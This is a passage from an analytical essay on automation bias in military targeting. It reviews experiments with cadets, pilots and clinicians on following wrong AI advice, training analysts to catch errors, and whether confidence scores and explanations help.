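The radiologists who followed wrong ratings were professionals, while most participants in the simulated cockpits and control rooms were students. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin give reasons why soldiers might do better or worse than either group. Officers are under pressure to decide fast, and many know too little about AI to see where it fails. But they also study military technology and expect to use it when lives depend on it, so they have good reason to learn its limits. The three researchers gave cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a test that Horowitz and Kahn had already tried on the public.

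### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

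In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, then received an adviser's opinion and could change their answer. The adviser was either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In the other rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Horowitz and Kahn compared how often people switched with how much they knew about AI. Their index of AI knowledge combined a short quiz, questions about how much people had heard about AI, and questions about programming and using AI products. People at the bottom of the index switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with roughly average scores, then fell to 16% at the top. It peaked higher for familiarity alone, going from 19% to 29% and back down to 22%.

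Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, beginners think they understand it but can't yet recognise its failures, and experienced people know when to rely on it.

That may be right, but the curve is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because it counts switches that correct a mistake on good advice as well as switches that abandon a right answer on bad advice. The better evidence comes from people who had done poorly in practice. Among those with little AI background, only about half of the switches between right and wrong answers were corrections, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. The right-hand end of the curve also depends on few people, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about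 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86. People who know a lot about AI probably also differ from others in many other ways.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour is specific to machines. Respondents switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst. They preferred the algorithm to the human only when the adviser was still in training.

### West Point cadets and young civilians

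The West Point experiment suggests that fairly junior personnel differ from the public at identifying aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn had defended their use of the public by arguing that such personnel would do this task in practice and that there was no reason to expect them to differ.

In May 2025 the researchers invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to take the same test for a very small amount of course credit, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with the 702 people across the nine countries in the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

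They counted errors only in the five easier rounds. In the harder ones, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
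| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The two pairs of rates for wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The lower pair, 3.9% and 9.0%, includes rounds in which the AI was right, so following it could not be a commission error. The higher pair comes from a statistical model of only the 870 rounds with wrong advice, and it adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and people's knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. Its 95% confidence intervals are 4.4–12.1% for cadets and 15.0–21.3% for civilians. On either measure, cadets switched to wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. The higher pair is more useful to a military because it measures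 what reviewers do when the software is wrong.

Cadets probably caught fewer than 92% of the AI's errors, because some misidentified the aircraft at the start and then received wrong advice that agreed with them. They do not count as following the advice, since they did not change their answers, but they did not catch the error either. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, cadets would have agreed with the wrong advice from the start in 23% of rounds and switched to it in another 8%, for a catch rate of about 69%. The same calculation gives about 34% for civilians. The real rates were probably lower, because the practice rounds had no time limit. If these figures are roughly right, most of the errors that cadets missed were their own misreadings of the picture, and only about a quarter came from deferring to the AI.

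### Did both groups reject correct advice equally often?

The researchers classed failure to switch after correct advice as algorithm aversion. The rate was almost the same in both groups, so the researchers concluded that whatever protected cadets from bad advice had not made them more willing to take good advice. They also concluded that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

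Neither conclusion is safe, because the measure seems to include people whose first answer was already right. The two groups received AI advice in 2,108 easier rounds. The advice was wrong in at least 870 of these, so it was right in at most 1,238. Participants "rejected" correct advice in 947 rounds, or at least 76% of the rounds in which it was right. Many of them must have kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

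The cadets may have done better here than the published comparison suggests. If their first answers were more accurate than the civilians', as they were in practice, fewer cadets needed to switch when the AI was right. To reach the same overall rate, they would have had to accept corrections more readily than civilians did. This makes it less likely that cadets resisted bad advice only because they were stubborn, although they switched less often in general.

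### Why the groups might differ

Cadets were better at the task. Civilians scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and a person who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser who may know more. In the full survey of 9,000, people who got no practice rounds right switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The gap between cadets and civilians remained large in a statistical model that controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so skill could still explain some of the gap.

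The surveys were also three years apart. The researchers argue that this matters little because the pictures had not changed and the average person still knew little about AI. But chatbots became widely available in those years, and the extra familiarity could have made young civilians more or less deferential, depending on where they started on Horowitz and Kahn's curve.

Cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, averaging 0.41 on the index against 0.25. Among the cadets, 14% got both quiz questions right, which almost nobody in the 2022 survey had managed. The researchers see this as a sign that cadets had moved past the peak of the curve. Their model gives little support to that explanation, since knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. However, they tested only for a steady rise or fall, and could have missed a rise followed by a fall. The experiment could not settle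 whether training at West Point accounts for the cadets' advantage.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing. The cadets' preference seems sensible, but it could not have helped them in the experiment because the researchers had made well-tested advisers wrong as often as the others. An analyst who hears that her software has "undergone extensive testing" could likewise have a sensible reason to trust it and still be misled.

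### From aircraft to nominations

This test's results may not apply to targeting analysts, because the West Point cadets who took it were about 22, had probably never worked in a targeting cell, and finished in a median of 12 minutes. The researchers say that sergeants, officers from other services and people later in their careers could be more or less prone to automation bias than the cadets.

Whether people answer before or after they get the advice probably matters more. Like Holbrook's participants, the cadets answered first, so they had to change their minds to make a commission error. An analyst who sees the software's answer first can make the same error just by agreeing, so 8.3% is probably too low an estimate of how often she would make it.

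The AI in the experiment was also wrong about as often as it was right. Analysts would soon become suspicious of software with that record if they knew about it, but the participants apparently got no feedback after practice, so they had little chance to learn how often the AI was wrong. Analysts may use software that is right far more often, which would give them better reason to defer to it.

An analyst's job is easier in one respect, because she usually has more than ten seconds. But the experiment involved no civilians, and the answer was always visible in the easier rounds. Like most earlier laboratory studies, it therefore did not test shared errors, and it did not measure omission errors either.

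### Experiments in Australia and Israel

Two other experiments put military participants in situations closer to a decision to use force. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy 12 film clips each, all about 20 seconds long. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team. A stranger appeared, carrying a weapon in some clips and a camera or a phone in others, and the gunner could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and the labels were sometimes wrong.

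The labels made no detectable difference to whether people shot. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes, but warn against assuming that soldiers would behave the same way in battle. A sample of 81 could also easily miss a modest effect, and the labels only named objects, without any instruction to shoot. The result is most relevant to the crew who see the target just before a strike. It is less relevant to an analyst who starts from a machine-drawn box around a truck, and hardly relevant to one who judges a score for membership of an armed group, because there is nothing to see.

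*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two of the largest experiments, which used a replica of a real targeting system and involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel in all. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software. More detailed information removed the difference.

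Shereshevsky argues that lawyers and ethicists have repeated the claim that soldiers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations so often that it could become conventional wisdom without much evidence. These experiments seriously challenge the claim because they involved military personnel and a realistic interface. Shereshevsky also calls them "a single study with clear limitations".

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, so comparing soldiers' trust in software with their trust in people can't by itself show whether they have it. For example, officers might approve 80% of the strikes that human colleagues propose and 70% of those that software proposes, when half of the proposals from each source are wrong. These officers would be more sceptical of the software, but they would still approve at least 40% of its wrong proposals. To find out whether soldiers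 rely on software too much, researchers would have to know which proposals were wrong and count how many of those the soldiers approved.

It is encouraging that soldiers are more cautious when expected collateral damage is high, because mistakes in those strikes would kill the most people. But this caution depends on the soldier knowing about the danger. If the file describes a building full of families as an empty barracks, the expected collateral damage will look low, and she will have no particular reason to hesitate.

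All three of these samples were military, so it is unclear whether the civilian officials who help set the rules for such systems would behave more like the cadets or more like the public.

### What officers say about trusting AI

Other researchers have asked military personnel how much they trust AI, without testing what they do with its advice. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In this conjoint experiment, the officers read about a large war against a powerful adversary and rated nine invented AI systems. The systems' features varied at random so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature affected trust. He converted the officers' answers to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

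Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, though one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Average trust was 0.68 when a human kept some control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths affected trust most, lowering it to 0.47 for systems that killed the most civilians.

These officers did not regard AI as infallible. However, the survey told them how precise each system was and how many civilians it would kill, which analysts often don't know. The sample was also small. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko puts it at nearly 100 officers and says that it does not represent the US military as a whole.

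The same article describes a survey of nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students across the United States to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept a less accurate system if it contributed a lot to the mission, which is worrying because they may one day approve targets. Other work on American cadets, by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in 2024, suggests more caution. The West Point researchers think this work and Lushenko's survey of officers suggest that military people trust AI in theory but take a "conservative" view of how to use and oversee it.

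According to Lushenko, earlier research found that the public, like his officers, supports AI more when it is accurate and leaves humans more control, though regulation matters less to the public than to the officers. The West Point cadets were more sceptical than young civilians of the claim that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Civilians agreed with it by a margin of 27 percentage points, while cadets disagreed by a margin of 7.

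Survey answers about trust in AI are an uncertain guide to behaviour. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, surveyed Americans about armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. They found strong support for the idea that people are willing to use AI they do not trust. An officer could likewise tell a researcher that she distrusts nomination software and still approve the targets it proposes, particularly if her unit gives her no other way to find them.

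The aircraft experiments allow a more direct comparison, because the same people answered questions about AI and then received its advice. Horowitz and Kahn report that people who trusted AI more were generally more willing to switch, especially when they believed it had been thoroughly tested. But among the cadets and young civilians who received wrong advice in the easier rounds, attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who followed that advice.

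## Do expertise and training protect analysts?

Analysts' abilities may predict better than their attitudes who will follow wrong advice. An analyst could be good at recognising rocket launchers, know that the software confuses launchers with long trucks under tarpaulins, or have practised catching such mistakes and overruling the software. People often call all of these "expertise" or "training", but someone can easily have one without the others. An image analyst with 20 years' experience may never have seen the new software fail, and a programmer who knows exactly why it fails may be unable to tell a launcher from a crane.

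### Skilled pilots and a false fire warning

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes an experiment in which professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator. Aviation Today reports that the simulator's displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that they could check five indicators of an engine fire besides the computer's warning message. The pilots therefore had the skill to recognise a fire and knew where to look for one, but nearly all of them shut down an engine because of a false warning.

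Many of them later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had not shown. An analyst who approves a false nomination might likewise sincerely remember evidence that was never in the footage. If so, her explanation to investigators would mix what she saw with what she expected to see.

A pilot could defend shutting down the engine, since an airliner can fly with one engine off and ignoring a real fire could be fatal. But the shutdown went against the rule the pilots themselves gave on the questionnaire. Aviation Today suggests another explanation, which is that a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the computer. An analyst who opens a file that software has assembled from 30 reports could easily feel the same way.

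The evidence on whether experience protects against automation bias is mixed. In the mammography experiment with made-up AI ratings, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice best, though they still followed it often. But Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation had not announced. One possible reason is that years in a job build both skill at the task and trust in a machine that has nearly always worked. The radiologists had never used the supposed AI system before the experiment, so they had plenty of skill but little of that trust.

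People may also fail to use the skills they have. In the first Berlin experiment of 2012, the students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis had learned to diagnose faults themselves, and nearly all the students who worked without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that both experts and novices show automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

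Skill still matters. An analyst who can't tell a launcher from a water truck will not notice when the software confuses them, however suspicious she is. The West Point cadets who resisted bad advice were also much better than the civilians at identifying aircraft.

### Teaching people how the machine fails

In her experiment comparing students working alone with students working in pairs, Skitka also tested whether a warning would help. She told some students that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and others that they *must*. She told a third group that they must check, and explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids and so make omission and commission errors.

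Crews who were told they could check obeyed an average of 3.8 of the six false instructions. Crews ordered to check obeyed 3.3, which was not a significant improvement. Those who also got the explanation obeyed 2.6. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and it made no difference.

This is a useful gain from a few minutes' teaching, but the best-taught crews still followed 43% of the false instructions. The explanation also did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because a false instruction can remind people of the lesson, but nothing does when the aid stays silent. To avoid omission errors, they would have to watch the instruments the whole time.

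A more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved far more teaching. In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. Half of the doctors were offered the model's unmodified recommendations, while the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

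Doctors with the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups were offered good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in correct leading diagnoses was about 29 points on the three cases where the second group's advice was flawed.

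The trial doesn't show that AI training fails, because every doctor had taken the course and nobody knows how untrained doctors would have done with the same errors. The comparison group also received good AI advice, which itself raises scores. In another trial by the same team, doctors who used the same model scored 71% and those with only conventional resources scored 43%, according to LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works. Some of the gap in the 2025 trial may therefore reflect the loss of that help rather than harm from wrong advice. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

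The trial does show that after 20 hours of teaching, the doctors' answers still depended heavily on whether the model was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that language models make automation bias more likely because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. The review found no study that had tested this directly. Such an effect would matter most for an analyst who has to find the one false statement in a finished target file with several pages of confident prose.

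Knowledge of a machine's weaknesses also goes out of date. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla drivers receive new versions of their driver-assistance software over the air, with written notes they can skip and no test afterwards, and then learn what the car can do by driving it. An analyst who has learned that her software mislabels long trucks may keep distrusting those labels after an update fixes the problem, and be unaware of new mistakes the update introduced.

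### Practising with a machine that fails

A trainer can let people experience an aid's failures instead of describing them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this in an experiment with 24 participants, published in 2008, using the same kind of simulated life-support system as the later Berlin studies. During training, some participants saw the aid make false diagnoses, while the others only heard that it might.

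Participants who had seen the false diagnoses in training later checked the aid's conclusions more thoroughly. The participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to be the ones who checked least, so the researchers recommended this training as a way to reduce commission errors, while warning that it might not eliminate them. The training's clear effect was on checking, and it was narrow. When the aid reported no fault, participants who had seen the false diagnoses watched the system no more closely than the others did.

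*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes a companion experiment on missed faults rather than wrong diagnoses. During training, the aid's diagnoses were always correct, but for about half of the 23 students it failed to report two of the ten faults. The experimenter told the students afterwards how many faults they had detected. The remaining students trained with an aid that made no errors, and were warned to check it.

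In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed a third:

| Share of students who made the error | Had experienced missed faults | Had only been warned |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice with faults that the alarm missed greatly reduced omission errors at first, but it did not reduce commission errors. The students seem to have treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions and lost trust only in the alarm. If analysts do the same, training with mislabelled trucks will teach them to question the software's labels, but they may still fail to look for children in the part of the yard that the software left unmarked. They would need to practise with both wrong labels and missing ones.

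The warned students had almost caught up by the second missed fault, which suggests that they learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from training. A military can't rely on analysts learning this way, because an analyst's first failure may kill civilians and she may never hear about it. In training, the mistake harms no one and the instructor can point it out immediately.

The benefit lasts at least two hours. In the second Berlin experiment of 2012, the students who saw the aid fail once at the start checked 97% of the necessary readings over the next two hours, compared with 92% for those who did not. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but never reached the other group's level. People could well drift back to old habits over a deployment of several months, though.

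Seeing failures can also make people too sceptical. Students in Dzindolet's study stopped trusting a reliable detector after watching it make mistakes. The Berlin students responded better, because they checked more instead of simply rejecting more. A trainer can tell which has happened only by counting both the correct and the wrong nominations that analysts reject after the course.

### What happens to skill when software does the searching

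Relying on training means assuming that analysts keep the skills they started with, and a study of colonoscopy gives some reason to doubt this. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. They compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

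The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop was not due to beginners failing to learn.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did about 1,380 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may have differed too. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less vigilant because they had got used to a machine that pointed things out. Vigilance might be quicker to restore than skill, but losing either can cause doctors to miss adenomas.

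Research covered in Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) suggests that pilots who rely too much on cockpit automation can similarly lose the critical thinking they need when something unexpected happens.

In the first Berlin experiment of 2012, students who used the diagnostic aid benefited as much from practice at diagnosing faults as students who worked without one. However, the group whose aid took over keeping the system stable developed less skill at doing that by hand. People seem to keep the skills they go on using, at least over a couple of days. The students with an aid were told to check every diagnosis, so they still did much of the diagnostic work themselves.

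An analyst who regularly examines raw footage may therefore stay good at judging whether a truck is a launcher, but she is likely to lose practice at searching footage in which nobody has marked anything. The colonoscopy study is most relevant to this loss, since it measured what doctors found without prompts and not how well they rejected false prompts. If the software goes down or misses something, she may fail to find the target herself.

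Analysts who review only machine nominations may be worse at catching the software's mistakes, though this is speculative. Someone who has searched hundreds of ordinary yards knows how often farmers park long vehicles under tarpaulins, and that knowledge helps them doubt a nomination. A reviewer who sees only what the software has picked out gets a distorted idea of what is normal. Experienced analysts can draw on what they learned before the software arrived. Recruits who have only ever reviewed nominations never learned this skill, so refresher training can't restore it.

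### How should militaries train analysts?

There is little public evidence about targeting analysts themselves. The US armed forces have long certified the specialists who measure target coordinates, but this tests their skill at that task. *What is Human in Judgment* reports that West Point introduces all its cadets to AI and to working with machines, but cadets are not working analysts. It is unclear what training or certification users of the Maven system must complete, or whether it includes any practice with false nominations. None of the research described here measured whether training helps people who verify real targets catch more errors.

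Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards to ensure users understand a system's capabilities and limits. That is sensible, but a written exam would test only knowledge. The pilots in the simulator would probably have passed one, since they answered the questionnaire correctly. A better qualification would require analysts to reject false nominations while approving good ones.

Practice with failures, followed by feedback, has the best support of the methods tested. The evidence comes from a few dozen students in one laboratory simulation and is far from conclusive, but the effects on checking and omission errors were clear, and the method suits a targeting cell well. An explanation of automation bias is worth adding because it takes little time and reduced commission errors in Skitka's experiment. There is much less reason to rely on orders to check, long experience or a general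 course on AI. Medical schools have begun to try combining explanation with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise.

Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic, stating in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-trained groups made many errors. But a military would still benefit if analysts with the training made fewer errors than those without it. For example, a course that raised the share of wrong nominations that analysts catch from 40% to 60% would cut wrong approvals by a third.

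The choice of failures would matter a great deal, as the Patriot crews' drills on generic threats showed. A course for analysts should include mislabeled trucks, people the software hasn't marked, and buildings whose database entries are years old. Instructors would need to change the cases whenever the software changed.

The old database entries require a different lesson from the others. The analyst has to learn to notice when every source in the file goes back to one old entry, and to ask for new intelligence. Trainers can teach that habit, but it will protect civilians only if the analyst's unit can spare a drone to collect the intelligence and is willing to wait for it.

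## Do confidence scores and explanations help analysts reject wrong nominations?

Designers can also try to help analysts by having the software show a score for how likely a nomination is to be right, or an explanation of how it reached its answer. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) recommends both. In one of its scenarios, a submarine's crew has to work out whether a nearby vessel is a warship or a fishing boat. The software marks the parts of the image that influenced its answer, and a person makes the decision. The paper warns that such software could label a vessel military just because that option scored slightly higher than the civilian one. A crew that saw two nearly equal scores would have a reason to look again.

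### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the software is right, so nine in ten nominations that score 0.9 should be correct. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of when people delegate questions to AI, notes that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, giving high scores to wrong answers and low scores to right ones. Engineers can improve the scores by comparing them with the truth on a set of test cases. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had to do this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* for software that judged whether product reviews were favourable. But the correction is reliable only while new cases resemble the test cases.

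Calibration can fail even if the detector itself works exactly as before. Suppose it flags 90% of targets and 5% of everything else. Near the front line, one object in five is a target, so 1,000 objects include 200 targets. The detector flags 180 of these and 40 of the 800 other objects, and 82% of its flags are right. The army then moves into a town where only one object in fifty is a target. Now 1,000 objects include 20 targets, and the detector flags 18 of them along with 49 of the 980 others. Only 27% of its flags are right. In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *h* the share of targets flagged and *f* the share of other objects flagged, then

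*share of flags that are right = hp ÷ [hp + f(1 − p)]*

If the screen still displays 82%, an analyst who trusts it will be badly misled. Engineers could recalculate the figure if they knew how common targets were in the town, but an army using a detector to find targets is unlikely to know that. *h* and *f* may also change, for instance if the town's water trucks look more like launchers than those in the test images did.

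The prevalence effect would also hamper people who searched images of the town themselves. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024) found the effect when people marked solar panels in aerial photographs, though the annotators missed panels more often than they marked false ones.

A confidence score can also be right on average but wrong for the nominations that endanger civilians. Suppose 1,000 nominations all score 0.9, and 800 are vehicles and 200 are houses. If 95% of the vehicles and 70% of the houses are real targets, 900 nominations are correct and the score is perfectly calibrated. But 30% of the houses are not targets, while the score leads the analyst to expect 10%.

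A confidence score can't reveal an error in the data it was computed from. If a database still lists a building as a barracks, the software will give it the same score whether soldiers or families live there now. Engineers who found that one entry in ten was out of date could lower every score to reflect that, but analysts still couldn't tell from the scores which entries were wrong. A score for membership of an armed group, like Lavender's, has the same limitation if it depends on a phone that has changed hands.

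### Do scores lead to better decisions?

The best evidence for displaying a machine's confidence comes from a study of pilots. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. The group that saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

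This is encouraging because the pilots were professionals and the aid could be wrong. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, an earlier icing experiment with 27 pilots, found that wrong information from an aid made pilots perform worse than those with no aid, especially when the display showed them what to do instead of the aircraft's condition. However, a pilot can see that a wrong response isn't working and try another, while an analyst usually gets no such signal between approving a nomination and the strike.

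In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people who saw an AI's confidence scores matched their trust to its reliability better, but their final predictions were no more accurate. The 72 participants predicted whether Americans in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year, using facts such as age and occupation, and then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Those who saw the scores relied on the AI much more when its confidence was above 80%, while the others chose its prediction about equally often regardless of its confidence.

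The likely reason is that the same cases were difficult for both the people and the AI. A low score correctly indicated that the AI might be wrong, but participants had no better answer, since their own predictions were less accurate than the AI's at every level of confidence. Zhang and colleagues also told some participants the person's marital status, which the AI didn't have. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the AI was almost as accurate without it.

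Human checks improved accuracy in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which an AI system and people recruited online fact-checked sentences written by a language model. The AI was more accurate overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of the human checkers was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

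A low confidence score is useful to an analyst if she can get better evidence than the software had. For example, it helps her decide where to send another drone flight. But if she has only the same blurred picture, the score will not make her any better at telling a launcher from a water truck.

Analysts who focus on nominations with low confidence scores can miss errors that have high scores. In each of Bansal's two sets of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of which had scores below the median, so a reader who concentrated on low scores would have found most of them. But a building with an outdated entry may get a very high score, and an analyst using the same strategy would give it the least attention.

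A high score may also make an analyst more confident in her own judgment. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high. Even a vague label can have an effect. The West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment* preferred advisers labeled "well-tested", though these were no more accurate.

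### Explanations that make wrong answers persuasive

Software can explain an AI's answer by highlighting the words that influenced it, colouring the important parts of an image in a "heatmap", listing the factors the AI weighed or writing out an argument. Advocates of these explanations hope that a person who sees bad reasons will reject the answer.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether an AI's confidence scores and explanations make people more accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, judged book reviews, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, while others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people with the answer and score were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for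 the AI alone and 82% for unaided people. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

This average combined two opposite effects. When the AI was right, explaining its answer tended to make people more accurate. When it was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes there. An explanation of this kind makes people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it is correct, but an analyst needs to reject a false nomination.

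Highlighting can also lead to omission errors, as the marks on mammograms did. A reader who sees a favourable opening sentence highlighted may stop reading before a damning last one.

Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance on the AI by also highlighting evidence for its second most likely answer whenever it was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the AI's top two answers on low-confidence questions helped when its first choice was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong.

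Heatmaps did not help doctors and nurses much. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. Advice from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The difference between those two losses was not statistically significant, although the study could not rule out a modest benefit from heatmaps.

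The biased models' faults were often obvious. Researchers presented one model, which had learned to estimate age, as a pneumonia detector. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmap highlighted the patient's bones instead of the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. To reject the model's advice, they would have needed to know what the colours meant, notice that they were in the wrong place, and then set the advice aside and read the X-ray afresh, a step the heatmap did not make easier.

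Heatmaps may add little even when the software is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmap-style explanations raised it to 88.5%. That further gain could easily be due to chance.

### Experiments with satellite images, camouflage and strikes

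There is little evidence about military tasks. Stephen Hood, a researcher at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, ran an experiment close to an analyst's work, in which experienced professionals counted four-door cars in blurred satellite images. Some participants saw a single suggested count, while others saw counts from six statistical models and a table of figures for choosing the best one (Hood, 2023, *The Devil You Don't Know*).

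People who saw the table counted more accurately, though they disliked the system more. They also wrongly believed that they relied on its advice more than the others did. The suggested counts were random numbers scattered around the right answer, so the table can't have helped by identifying good advice. It may have made people work harder. In a second experiment, on counting errors in a text, Hood found that professionals were more accurate when they could choose between the simple and the detailed display, whichever they chose. Neither experiment tested whether people reject a false label.

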